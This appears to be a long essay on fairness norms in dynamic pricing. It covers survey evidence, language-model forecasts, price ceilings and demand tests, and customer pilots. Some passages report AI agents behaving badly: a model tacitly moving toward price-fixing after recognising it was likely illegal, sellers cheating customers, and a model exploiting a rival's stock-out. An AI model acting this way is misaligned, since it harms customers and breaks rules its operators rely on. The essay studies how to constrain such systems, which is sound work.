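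Finally, people judge the cases that the model ranks as likely to cause anger and those that would affect many customers or much revenue. They should also judge a random sample of the rest, because checking only the cases the model flags would miss those it wrongly rated as harmless.

The random sample can also be used to correct the model's average forecast, through a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model reads 1,000 planned price changes and predicts that, on average, 30 percent of people will object to a change. People then judge a random 40 of them, and the share who object averages 10 points higher than the model predicted for those 40. The corrected average for all 1,000 is 40 percent. The method doesn't correct the forecast for any single change, which could still be wrong by much more than 10 points.

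Another method is to choose the personas by theory and fit their proportions to human data. In the experiments on dividing money, Horton and colleagues used personas that cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about themselves. They fitted the mixture to people's choices in one set of games and tested it on a different set, where its average squared error was about half that of the same models without personas. A pricing team could try personas who believe that a price may rise only to cover costs, that sellers should pass on savings, or that a shop may charge whatever people will pay. Nobody seems to have tested this on price vignettes, so the team would have to test the mixture on cases it had not used for fitting.

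None of this turns a forecast of opinion into a forecast of sales, since models learn mainly from what people write.

### Language models as price setters

Most experiments on language models as price setters study competition, not fairness. Typically, two models act as rival sellers, and researchers check whether prices stay above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) used a prompt that made maximizing the user's long-run profit the model's "TOP PRIORITY". A model that charges high prices under this instruction may only be following it.

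Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether training can change this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on choices in simple economic games. One version learned to pursue its own payoff, and a "moral" version learned to balance its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Each version then played a seller competing against a copy of itself. Each unit cost $1 to supply, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93.

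| Model | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt notes that undercutting sells more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Self-interested | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral sellers charged the least under both prompts. Under the profit prompt, they charged 20 cents less than the untrained model, but changing the prompt alone lowered the untrained model's price by 31 cents. So the instructions had at least as much influence as the training. The test was small, with three runs of 300 rounds for each pair and prompt.

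It is also unclear why moral training lowered prices. The sellers were the only players, and a formula represented the customers. If each seller chose the price that would earn it the most when both charged the same, it would choose the monopoly price. The morally trained sellers charged less than that, so they may have learned something from the training games other than the principle Lu and colleagues meant to teach. The experiment doesn't show whether these sellers would avoid raising prices during a heat wave.

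In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) study a setting closer to the relationship between a seller and its customers. The sellers, like car mechanics, know what a customer needs when the customer does not. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, played all the sellers and buyers. With no instruction about what to value, the sellers tried to cheat their customers whenever the rules allowed it, as they did when told to be selfish. When they were told to value equality or everyone's total payoff, dishonesty almost disappeared in markets that lasted one round.

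Honest sellers could lose money. Those who valued the total payoff attracted customers by setting ruinously low prices. Over 16 rounds, sellers who valued equality rarely provided too little service, but they provided unnecessary service more often. A broad instruction to be good may therefore change much more than the behavior a company wants to prevent. The sellers knew their customers were other AI agents, so they might treat people differently.

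The buyers paid attention to how high a price was but ignored what the markup revealed about the seller's motives. A synthetic panel whose simulated shoppers look only at the price would miss much of what real customers object to.

Results for one model or one setup may not apply to another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared four models as sellers. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the way a seller connects a model to its market can determine whether prices stay high. Models could keep prices high when they set a price every period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, but they moved toward competitive prices when they received summaries and updated their pricing every 25 periods. A company that approves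 a model and its prompt should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes what data the model sees or how often the model sets prices.

### When demand rises

None of these experiments raises demand while keeping the seller's cost the same, as a test of the fairness norm requires. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which a model tries to make a profit running a vending machine business for a year. In one version, several models compete at the same location. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a rival machine ran out of Kit Kats, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 immediately raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 percent.

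If the buyers were ordinary customers, this closely resembles the 1986 drugstore that raised its prices while its only competitor was closed. But Futurism describes the buyers as desperate competitors who needed stock, and people may not mind one business charging another more. Either way, one event in a simulation that rewards profit does not show how often models raise prices this way or what they would do under a different instruction.

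A later run shows more clearly that a model can know a rule and still not follow it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices with its rivals could break US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. If a model can do that with a written law, a company has little reason to expect it to follow an unwritten norm just because it can describe the norm correctly.

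The team could use the fan shop for the missing test. They would tell a model how demand responds to price and ask it to set a price in an ordinary week, in a heat wave, and in a week when the wholesale cost has doubled. They would repeat each case many times, both with an instruction to maximize profit and with no stated goal. A model that pursues only profit should charge about $16 in both the heat wave and the week of higher costs, while one that follows the norm should stay near the ordinary $13 in the heat wave and charge more only when the cost has gone up.

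In a separate session, the team asks the same model what share of customers would call each price unfair. If the model predicts little anger at a $16 heat-wave price, the team has a forecasting problem, which better data might solve. If it predicts widespread anger and charges $16 anyway, a more accurate forecast will not help, and the team will have to restrict the prices the model can set.

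## Writing the norms into a pricing system

To restrict an optimizer's prices, a team has to turn survey answers about shovels, lettuce and rents into instructions that software can follow. The if-then rules from the 1986 surveys are a start, but they cover only the cases the surveys asked about. The team has to decide how the system will apply these rules and what it will do when none fits.

### Why no list of unfair price rises is complete

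Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal designers give an AI system with the contract an employer gives a worker. An ideal contract would state the right action and the payment for it in every situation. Real contracts never do, because nobody can foresee every situation, extra terms cost money to write, and some terms would depend on facts that a court could not check. Designers of AI systems face similar obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard gaps in a system's goal as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

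In the paper's main example, a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when a vase stands in her way she walks around it, because she could lose money, her job or her good name if she broke it. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

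A shop manager told to earn as much as possible this summer will assume that this doesn't include doubling the price of water for people who look faint. A pricing optimizer given the same goal has only its objective, its demand model and whatever limits the team wrote down.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all the missing norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. For example, nobody minds about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. They conjecture that an AI system will instead need to predict which actions a community would punish and count that punishment against them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models.

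Recent experiments suggest that software can now fill some gaps. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time. A model can therefore probably supply ordinary unwritten terms, but it is less reliable about those peculiar to a company or community. An instruction such as "maximize weekly profit" also gives a model almost no evidence to work from, compared with the many pages of a contract.

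Learning a norm from punishment alone is harder. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language model among others that answered it only if it followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. A model with only a memory of past exchanges mostly failed to learn the rule. Models with extra components for inferring rules did better, but they also copied the group's irrelevant habits, even when the researchers penalized copying. A pricing system that learned only from complaints might similarly stop raising prices on hot days and abandon a new label design it introduced the same week. The hidden rules were deliberately arbitrary, though, whereas people have written a great deal about price gouging.

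The argument from incomplete contracts is also weaker for prices than for robots. A robot can do countless things to a room, while an optimizer sets prices from inputs that the team can list. The team can't list every unfair reason for a price rise, but it can list the few reasons it accepts, such as a higher cost or the end of a genuine discount. For any other reason, the system keeps the old price or sends the decision to a person. If the list omits an acceptable reason, the company usually loses some revenue instead of causing a public row.

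### Penalties that the optimizer can outweigh

Suppose a shop buys bottled water for $1.00 a bottle and normally sells it for $2.00. On an ordinary day it sells 300 − 100p bottles at a price of p dollars, so $2.00 is the most profitable price. On a very hot day it can sell 420 − 100p. Its costs haven't changed, but the optimizer proposes $2.60, which would earn a profit of $256, compared with $220 at $2.00. The team expects about 75 percent of customers to call the increase unfair, based on the answers about shovels and apples.

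A pricing system can handle a proposed price increase that may break fairness norms in three main ways. A hard block rejects an increase made for a reason the norms don't accept, however profitable it is. A penalty reduces the predicted profit of a price that customers are likely to resent, then lets the optimizer choose the price. Referral hands the decision to a person.

The simplest penalty depends on the size of the increase. If the team subtracts $100 from the day's profit for every dollar added to the price, the best hot-day price falls to $2.10. The surveys suggest that most customers would resent even this 5 percent increase. If the wholesale cost rises by 60 cents on an ordinary day, the same penalty keeps the price at $2.00, although most people would accept an increase in that case.

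A better penalty depends on the share of people who will object. It could be $60 times that share, or $45 when 75 percent object. On the hot day the higher price would earn only $36 more, so the price stays at $2.00. But on an even hotter day, when the shop can sell 480 − 100p bottles at price p, the best price is $2.90 and the extra profit is $81, so the price goes up despite the penalty.

The penalty also fails when customers have nowhere else to buy. Suppose the only other shop nearby closes on an ordinary day. The first shop still sells 100 bottles at $2.00, but each 10-cent increase now loses it 2 sales instead of 10. The most profitable price is $4.00, and the extra profit of $80 again exceeds the penalty.

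The $45 penalty for upsetting customers is a guess, because so few studies measure what a breach costs. If it were accurate, the optimizer would be right to accept it in order to earn $81, but the true cost probably rises in cases like this one. People objected most of all to the landlord who exploited his tenant's dependence, and a $4.00 bottle of water is more likely to make the news than a $2.60 one. The team could make the penalty grow with the profit, but a penalty that always exceeds the profit has the same effect as blocking the increase.

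Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticize fixed penalties in the training of neural networks. Engineers who use a penalty instead of a limit set only how much weight a requirement gets, not what the system must achieve, so they have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, which took seven training runs in one example. That matters less for a shop that can recalculate a price in seconds. Their objection about accountability matters more, because anyone can lower a penalty and describe it as tuning, whereas raising a limit is a visible change.

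Training a language model to prefer moral choices, as Lu and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. It may lower the model's prices on average, but it doesn't set a maximum price that anyone can check.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for goals that a team is willing to trade off against other goals. Passing cost savings on to customers is a good candidate for this treatment, because the public is divided over how much of a saving a seller may keep.

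### Blocking an increase because of its reason

Some emergency laws already set price limits that software could apply. In California, the L.A. County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs tells businesses that they may raise prices by more than 10 percent in an emergency area only if their suppliers' prices caused the increase. Even then, according to *Price Gouging*, a guide from the state's emergency agency, Cal OES, the new price may be at most 10 percent above the total of the seller's cost and its customary markup. If the water's wholesale cost rose from $1.00 to $1.60 and the shop customarily added $1.00, the limit would be $2.86.

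Other laws are too vague to program. R Street Institute's *New York's Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* says that phrases such as "unconscionably excessive" have left merchants and courts unsure what is prohibited. New York made its law more precise in January 2026. According to Ryan (2026) in *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules*, raising the price of an essential product by more than 10 percent during an "abnormal disruption" of the market now counts as presumptive evidence of gouging. For a seller with more than 30 percent of the market, any increase is presumed to be gouging, but the seller can rebut this by showing that its profit per sale stayed the same, a test very close to dual entitlement. The state also proposed a rule on when extreme temperatures count as a disruption, so the $2.60 hot-day price could also turn out to be unlawful.

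Uber has operated under a block of this kind. Snyder (2014), in *Emergency in New York?*, reports that the company agreed to limit its emergency prices after accusations of gouging during Hurricane Sandy. The cap confines fares to the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices, according to Fox Business' *NY attorney general reaches deal with car service Uber*. This exclusion keeps a few unusually high fares from raising the cap, but if high fares were common in those 60 days, the cap will be high too. Someone also has to tell the system when an emergency is over. During a later snowstorm, the limit was to last until New York's mayor declared the snow emergency over, according to Digital Trends' *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*.

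The fairness norm also applies on ordinary busy days, when no official declares anything. For those days the shop can use a ceiling based on dual entitlement:

highest fair price = reference price + increase in what the shop paid for the item.

With costs unchanged, the ceiling for the water is $2.00. If the shop paid 60 cents more for the bottle, it is $2.60.

The ceiling alone is not enough, because a higher cost is not the only good reason for an increase. Shops also end discounts, respond to competitors, introduce new products and revise their regular prices once or twice a year. To allow some of these increases but not the hot-day one, the system has to check whether demand is the reason for a proposed price.

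Software sold as "fair" may not check whether a price increase breaks consumers' fairness norms. *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Maestre, Duque and colleagues, 2018) builds fairness into the optimizer's objective using Jain's index, which gives a perfect score when every group of customers gets the same treatment. Raising the price to $2.60 on a hot day would still get a perfect score if everyone paid it. Other published definitions also compare groups, and *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites a proof that four of them can't all hold at once. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) treats fairness as a hard limit and finds that the most profitable price then no longer always rises with demand. Such a limit can therefore restrain surge pricing, but buyers should ask how the software defines fairness.

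### Testing whether demand caused the increase

A demand model may combine hundreds of inputs, and none of them is labeled as the reason for a price. The team can look for the reason by running the optimizer a second time, as if demand were normal:

1. Keep the day's actual costs.
2. Replace every input that reflects demand, such as temperature, time of day, recent sales and stock levels, with its value on a comparable ordinary day.
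3. Use the demand model as it was before the hot spell.
4. Compare the new price with the original proposal.

For the water, the price falls from $2.60 back to $2.00. The whole increase disappears, so demand caused it.

The second step has to include all the demand inputs because some can stand in for others. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) defines proxy features as inputs that can be used to estimate another input. If the team changes only the temperature, the model may still infer the heat from ice cream sales. The altered data would also pair a cool day with hot-day sales, a combination that has probably never appeared in the model's training data. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) makes the more general point that when variables are related, changing only one does not show what would really have happened.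 Copying all the demand inputs from a real ordinary day avoids both problems. The team can repeat the test with 20 such days and take the median result, in case one of them was unusual.

The third step matters if the company retrains its model often. A model retrained after a week of heat may predict strong sales even from ordinary inputs. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) separates changes in the model from changes in its inputs, and the test should too.

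When cost and demand change together, how much of a price increase the team attributes to each can depend on which one it resets first. Suppose another shop's optimizer sets the price of water at 2 times its cost on ordinary days and 2.6 times on hot ones. If the cost rises from $1.00 to $1.60 on a hot day, the price goes from $2.00 to $4.16. The heat adds 96 cents at the new cost but would have added 60 cents at the old one. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* averages over the possible orders, which gives 78 cents. The shop should instead keep today's cost and reset only demand, because it needs to know what it would charge today if demand were normal, which is $3.20.

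But $3.20 is still too high, because the shop would be charging $1.20 more when its cost rose by only 60 cents. The test catches increases caused by demand, but it misses a constant percentage markup, which raises the shop's profit when its cost rises, so the shop needs the ceiling as well as the test.

The test also depends on what counts as demand. If a competitor raises its price because of the heat and the optimizer follows, the reason is partly demand and partly the competitor. The Canadians objected less to such increases when competitors had moved first, so a person should review them. A company that supplies itself could also inflate its reported costs by raising the price it charges its own shops, so the system should count only what the company paid to others, including its workers.

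### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Referral resembles how courts complete a contract by supplying a missing term once a dispute arises. It suits cases where customers might reasonably choose different reference prices, the forecast is close to an even split, or the reason for the increase isn't on the list.

Human review doesn't suit large numbers of cases. If a chain of 100 shops changes 1,000 prices a day in each shop, and 1 percent of the changes are doubtful, reviewers have 1,000 cases to judge every day, which takes more than 33 hours at two minutes each. With that workload, they will probably approve almost everything. It is better for reviewers to judge each type of price change once, such as "return from a cool-day discount", and for the software to apply their decision to similar cases.

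The old price should stay in force while a proposed increase awaits review. Otherwise, customers may pay a higher price throughout a hot day before anyone has decided whether to allow it. Reviewers should not earn a bonus on the extra profit, and they should see the reason for the increase before they see how much money it would make.

### Bottled water on a hot day

The table applies all three designs to the water. In the first case, the wholesale cost is unchanged. In the second, it has risen by 60 cents on the same hot day. In the third, the regular price is $2.60 and the shop takes 60 cents off on cool days. The penalty is again $60 times the share of customers expected to object.

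| | Cost unchanged | Wholesale cost up 60 cents | Regular price $2.60, discounted on cool days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per bottle | $1.00 | $1.60 | $1.00 |
| Optimizer's proposal | $2.60 | $2.90 | $2.60 |
| Its proposal if demand were normal | $2.00 | $2.30 | $2.00 |
| Ceiling | $2.00 | $2.60 | $2.60, if the regular price is genuine |
| Customers expected to object | 75% | 21% at $2.60, 75% above it | 42% |
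| Decision with a hard block | Keep $2.00 | Charge $2.60 | Charge $2.60, if the regular price is genuine |
| Decision with the penalty | Keep $2.00 | Charge $2.60 | Charge $2.60 |
| Decision by referral | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer sees the invoice and allows $2.60 | Reviewer checks how often customers paid $2.60 |
| Special item in the record | The day's temperature and the result of the demand test | The invoice, and when the old stock ran out | Bottles sold at each price |

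The forecasts come from the most similar questions in the 1986 surveys. Customers may answer differently about water, which is more of a necessity than a new car.

With the cost unchanged, all three designs reach the same decision, but only the block would reach it again on the hotter day, when the penalty was too small. Referral also works, but it wastes the reviewer's time on a case the rules already settle.

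With the higher wholesale cost, the optimizer proposes $2.90 in response to both the cost and the heat. In the test, 60 of the 90 cents come from the heat, so a block on all demand-driven increases would allow only $2.30. That rule would be stricter than the public's norm, since people accepted a grocer passing on a full 30-cent cost increase during a lettuce shortage. The system should apply the ceiling instead, because at $2.60 the shop earns its usual $1.00 a bottle. If the shop still has bottles that it bought for $1.00, it should sell those for $2.00 first, because most people objected when a grocer raised the price of peanut butter already in stock.

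The discount case is the hardest. The demand test flags the increase because the price would be $2.00 if demand were normal. But if customers regard $2.60 as the regular price, the increase only ends a discount, as at the car dealer. The team could require that at least half the bottles sold in the past 90 days sold for $2.60. That threshold is arbitrary, and asking customers what they think the water normally costs would be better. A reviewer can settle the question with one decision that covers all the shop's drinks.

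The penalty allows $2.60 in this case, even though none of this has been checked. It is based on the 42 percent forecast as given, and that forecast assumes the regular price is genuine.

For every decision, the system should also store the old and new prices, the optimizer's inputs, both of its proposals, the version of the rules, and the name of any reviewer. Ryan advises New York businesses to document cost increases when they happen, since poor records can defeat a legal defense. The records also help with pricing, because when the wholesale cost falls back to $1.00, the system can find every price increase based on the higher cost and propose lowering the price.

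### Overblocking, empty shelves and stale rules

A block will reject a fair increase if the cost behind it isn't in the system. Suppose the water runs low and an employee works overtime to collect 160 more bottles from a distant warehouse, at an extra cost of $48, or 30 cents a bottle. The shop could fairly charge $2.30. But if the system counts only wholesale invoices, the ceiling stays at $2.00, and next time the manager may not send anyone. New York's rules recognize labor, storage and distribution as legitimate costs, and a pricing system should do the same. Managers need a quick way to enter such a cost and attach a receipt.

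The team can estimate how often the system wrongly blocks price increases by describing a random sample of the blocked increases in vignettes and asking customers whether they would accept each increase. If customers would accept a third of them, the rules are too strict or the cost data are incomplete.

A shop can run out of stock even when the system is right to block a price increase. At $2.00, customers want 220 bottles on the hot day, so if the shop has only 160, some of them go without. The shop then earns $160 instead of the $256 it would have earned at $2.60, so obeying the norm costs it $96 rather than $36.

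Kahneman and colleagues predicted such shortages wherever demand varies more than cost. They noted that most ski hotels charge more in peak weeks but still have more would-be guests than rooms, and that sellers often keep their usual prices after disasters even when supplies are short. The norm restricts only the price, so the shop can still use its demand forecast to order more water before a hot weekend, and it can limit each customer to a few bottles.

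The reference price can also drift. Suppose the system ignores increases of up to 2 cents a week, to allow for rounding, and measures each increase from the previous week's price. After a year of 2-cent increases, the price of the water has risen from $2.00 to $3.04 and the system has never flagged an increase. The system should measure from the last price that a cost increase or a reviewer justified.

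Finally, customers may change their minds, so a system with an old rule may block a price they have come to accept or allow one they no longer tolerate. Each rule should therefore carry the date of the survey behind it and expire unless someone repeats the survey. Once a rule has expired, the system should refer the cases that rule covered to a person, because an expired rule is no evidence that customers now approve.

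## Trying a price change on customers and explaining it

A price change that passes the survey and the system's rules still rests on a forecast, so the next step is to try it on some customers. Suppose a chain of shops has sold bottled water for $2.60 every day for years and now wants to take 60 cents off on cool days. Judging by the car dealer question, most people would accept the return to $2.60 when the weather turns hot. But after a long cool spell, customers may think of $2.00 as the normal price.

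### What an ordinary price test misses

The usual method is an A/B test, in which the seller sets a different price for randomly chosen shoppers or shops for a few weeks and compares sales. A test of the water price would probably look like a success, because more people buy a bottle at $2.00. But it would end before anyone knew whether customers resented paying $2.60 again in July. It would also count only water sales, while the catalog customers who felt cheated stopped buying other products too, and stayed away for more than two years.

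Customers in an A/B test don't know the pricing policy. Someone who sees water at $2.60 on a hot Tuesday can't tell whether the price depends on the weather, the supplier or chance. The test measures how people respond to the price alone, and they may respond quite differently once they know how the shop chose it.

A short test can also exaggerate the harm from a price increase. *Reference-Dependent Pricing* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with a company that sells fresh food from vending machines in offices, hospitals and schools. Of 818 locations, 367 kept their old prices, 286 charged 3 percent more and 165 charged 6 percent more, for three to six months. In the first group to raise prices by 3 percent, visits fell sharply and then recovered. Visitors remained less likely to buy, but by the end Xu found no clear effect on the quantity sold or on revenue, so a two-week test would have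 greatly overstated the harm.

These increases were small and lasting, so customers had a chance to get used to them. Customers have less chance to get used to a surcharge that comes and goes with the weather.

Xu then offered the same discounted price at machines that had previously charged different amounts. Where the earlier price had been 1 percent higher, revenue during the discounted hours was about 0.1 percent higher, though the effect disappeared after about a month. People seem to compare a price with what they used to pay, so the chain's cool-day discount could make $2.60 harder to charge later. In Xu's simulations, a company that accounted for this comparison earned about 28 percent more profit than one that relied on a standard A/B test.

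### Announcing the policy in some towns

A better pilot varies what customers know as well as what they pay. It assigns whole towns at random, because neighbors talk to each other and read the same local news.

| Towns | Price of water | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $2.60 every day | Nothing new |
| Group B | $2.60, or $2.00 on cool days | The day's price on the shelf label |
| Group C | The same as in group B | Posters say that the regular price is $2.60 and the discount ends in hot weather |

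Comparing B with A shows how customers respond to the prices, and comparing C with B shows how they respond to the policy. If the posters go up a month before the first discount, the team can also see how people react to a plan before anyone has paid a new price. The trouble at Wendy's began with that kind of reaction.

Random assignment can still put most of the poorer towns in one group by chance. *Optimizing Scalable Targeted Marketing Policies with Constraints* (Lu, Simester and Zhu, 2023) describes "similarity constraints", which limit how differently a company may treat different groups of customers. One example requires a company to treat zip codes with many African American households similarly to those with few. The chain can apply the same idea by sorting its towns by income and region and drawing some from each category for every group.

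The team should follow everyone who bought water before the pilot and record all their purchases for at least a year, so that the data include a second summer. Average spending per visit is a poor substitute, since a customer who never comes back doesn't lower it. The team should also count complaints made to cashiers and on social media, not just those sent to head office.

Varying prices by location can keep the groups fairly separate. In Xu's study, about 98 percent of customers saw only one price level. News spreads between groups more easily. If the posters in group C cause a national row, sales will fall in groups A and B too, and a comparison between towns will show little or no harm. The team therefore also needs a forecast of what the chain would have sold without the pilot.

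A pilot needs a surprisingly large number of towns. Let σ be the standard deviation, across towns, of the yearly change in sales, and δ the loss that the team wants to be able to detect. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

If σ is 8 percent, detecting a 5 percent loss takes about 40 towns per group, and detecting a 2 percent loss takes about 250. With 20 towns per group, the pilot would reliably detect only losses of about 7 percent or more. In the fan shop, a permanent loss of 2 percent canceled the gain from a high-priced week in little more than two months. A finding of no significant loss is therefore weak reassurance, and the team should report the largest loss consistent with its data.

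### Stopping rules

Before the pilot begins, the team should write down what will end it, because people who have spent months on a plan can explain away almost any bad week. Suppose the pilot towns normally produce 10 complaints about prices a week, and the team will stop if they reach 20 in a week. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone would produce that many in about one week in 290, which gives a six-month pilot about a 9 percent chance of a false alarm. That is reasonable when stopping does little harm.

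The team can stop the trial for harm at any time, but it should judge success only on a date fixed in advance. If it checks sales 20 times and stops as soon as the groups differ significantly at the 5 percent level, it has about a 25 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists.

The rules also need to cover what happens to customers when a pilot ends. Ending the chain's pilot would take away a discount that customers have begun to expect, which may annoy them more than the pilot did. The posters should give an end date from the start, and the team should keep tracking purchases after the pilot, because customers can still resent a price after it is withdrawn.

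### Tests that offend customers

A price test can break a fairness norm simply because some people pay more than others. Instacart's random tests offended shoppers once they learned of them. PBS NewsHour's *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025) reports that shoppers saw five prices between $3.99 and $4.79 for a dozen eggs from one Washington store. Instacart then promised that it would no longer "support any item price testing services", which ruled out better tests on its platform as well as the disputed one.

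A price test can also mislead the seller when customers compare prices. In the laboratory study *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, people were less likely to buy when their price was higher than another customer's and more likely when it was lower. Both reactions widen the gap in sales between a test's high and low prices, so the seller would overestimate how sensitive customers are to a price that everyone pays.

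Some customers also object to discounts that only others receive. Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht (2024), in *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination*, ran six online studies with 3,951 participants, who bought an identical item from one of two stores. In some versions, one store began charging low-income customers half price and everyone else the same price as before. Better-off customers could stay for free or pay a fee to switch to the other store. In the first three studies, 30 to 40 percent consistently avoided the store with the discount, and many said it had unfairly passed them over.

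The switching fee was only 3 cents, and real shops give discounts to students and pensioners without losing a third of their customers. But the studies show some people mind another customer's discount even when it costs them nothing.

Assigning prices by town makes side-by-side comparisons less common. The chain can also tell customers that it is running a trial and refund the difference to anyone who asks. It could instead charge everyone the same price and change it weekly, but then people who bought in an expensive week would soon see the water sold for less, which is what drove away the catalog customers. Under any design, someone outside the company may compare the prices. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) compared Uber and Lyft prices and found that consumers got very different prices for the same rides.

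### Giving customers a reason

Most of the Canadians surveyed in the 1980s accepted a price increase after an interviewer told them that the seller's costs had gone up. Real customers hear this from the seller, who, unlike the interviewer, has something to gain.

In a ten-month test, a Canadian self-storage company raised customers' rents by 5 or 15 percent and randomly varied the reason it gave. According to Subscription Insider's *The Reason You Give for a Price Increase Can Affect Churn* (2026), some customers read about higher operating costs, some about planned improvements, and some about high demand or a lack of competing options. Others got no reason, and all the reasons given were true.

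Customers who read about costs or improvements left about as often as those who got no explanation. Those who read about market conditions were 29.5 percent less likely to leave, although the dual entitlement principle suggests that the cost explanation should have done best.

The researchers explain this in Inside Retail's *Shoppers are more skeptical about companies' justifications for price hikes*. Customers still thought the market explanation was relatively unfair, but it made them expect trouble finding storage elsewhere. The researchers also suggest that after years of inflation, people hear "higher costs" as an empty excuse because every company says it.

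The size of the effect is uncertain, since the experiment divided 1,655 customers among 15 groups, according to the thesis by Damavandi, one of the researchers. Moving out of a storage unit is also much more work than buying water from another shop, so a message about scarcity might have no such effect on people buying water. Still, the experiment shows that keeping customers is different from satisfying them. A manager who chose the message with the best retention would be keeping customers by telling them they have few alternatives. Nearly everyone in the 1986 survey condemned the landlord for exploiting a similar lack of alternatives.

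Some ways of describing a cost do seem to improve opinions of a price:

- Ferguson and Scholder Ellen found that people thought a brief explanation fairer for a small increase and a detailed account of costs fairer for a large one.
- AlphaGalileo's *Customers are more willing to accept price increases* reports that messages about paying for teachers, chefs or artists worked better than messages about administration, marketing or buildings.
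- *Labor or Material Cost Justifications* finds that customers sometimes prefer to hear about higher labor costs than about dearer materials, because they feel some responsibility for the workers.

An explanation may matter less than whether people like the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an experiment that compared five ways of explaining an algorithm's decisions to non-experts. The explanations generally helped people understand the decisions, but people judged fairness more by whether the outcome was favorable. The decisions were not about prices, but a shopper who pays 60 cents more for water may react similarly.

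The surveys and the storage experiment are compatible if a reason changes people's judgment only when they believe it. "Our supplier raised its price by 60 cents on May 1, and so did we" is easier to believe than "due to rising costs", especially if the shop has lowered its price when a cost fell. The pilot can test whether such a message would keep more customers than saying nothing.

### Is a discount for quiet times manipulation?

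Two shops might both charge $2.60 for water on hot days and $2.00 on cool ones. If one calls the hot-day price a surcharge and the other calls the cool-day price a discount, the second shop can expect far fewer objections. A critic could reasonably call the discount label manipulation, since it makes people feel better about the price without improving what they get.

The strongest reply is that the two shops have made different commitments. By calling $2.60 its regular price, the second shop tells customers the most they will have to pay. If a record heat wave made $2.90 the most profitable price, the shop could not charge it without visibly breaking that commitment, whereas a shop that adds a surcharge has set no maximum. Customers who know the regular price can also plan ahead and buy a few bottles on a cool day. If this reply is right, customers object less to the second shop because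 it offers them better terms.

This defense depends on the price history. It clearly works for the chain that has always charged $2.60, because its hot-day customers pay the same as last year and its cool-day customers pay less. A shop that used to charge $2.00 every day and now lists $2.60 with a cool-day discount has only disguised a surcharge, because nobody pays less than before and hot-day customers pay 60 cents more.

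Even an honest ceiling doesn't help customers who can't wait for a cool day, such as a roofer who needs water at noon in July. There is also no evidence that the people who excused the car dealer were thinking about commitments. They may just have liked the word "discount" better.

The team can check this by showing survey respondents both descriptions together, along with this year's and last year's prices. If respondents still object to the discount far less often, they support the distinction even when they can see that the amounts are equal. If the difference disappears, the wording worked only because customers hadn't seen both descriptions and the prices, and the shop should not rely on it.

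### Promising what the system will never do

A seller can also tell customers in advance which reasons it will never use to raise a price. Walmart did this on September 25, 2026, while it was installing digital shelf labels. Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026) reports that in June an executive had said only that surge pricing was "not our approach". In the September letter, the chief executive, John Furner, also made a promise about the future. He wrote that Walmart does not vary its prices by shopper or by hour, "and we won't", and that neither a hot afternoon nor a sudden rush for an item is "a reason to charge you more" (D'Innocenzio, *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices*, 2026).

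The promise also covers Walmart's AI shopping assistant, Sparky. According to *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant* (Dina, 2026), Sparky will not raise prices based on what shoppers tell it or hide cheaper products that meet their needs. Furner said that prices may still go up when an item costs more to buy or transport. His position is close to the dual entitlement principle, because it rules out the reasons for raising prices that most people reject and keeps the one that most people accept.

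The wording is specific enough to check. A shopper can photograph a price label at noon and again at six. A Walmart team could rerun the pricing software with demand set to normal and see whether any price changes. Dina reports that Walmart will test its technology against the commitments and that staff will keep overseeing prices.

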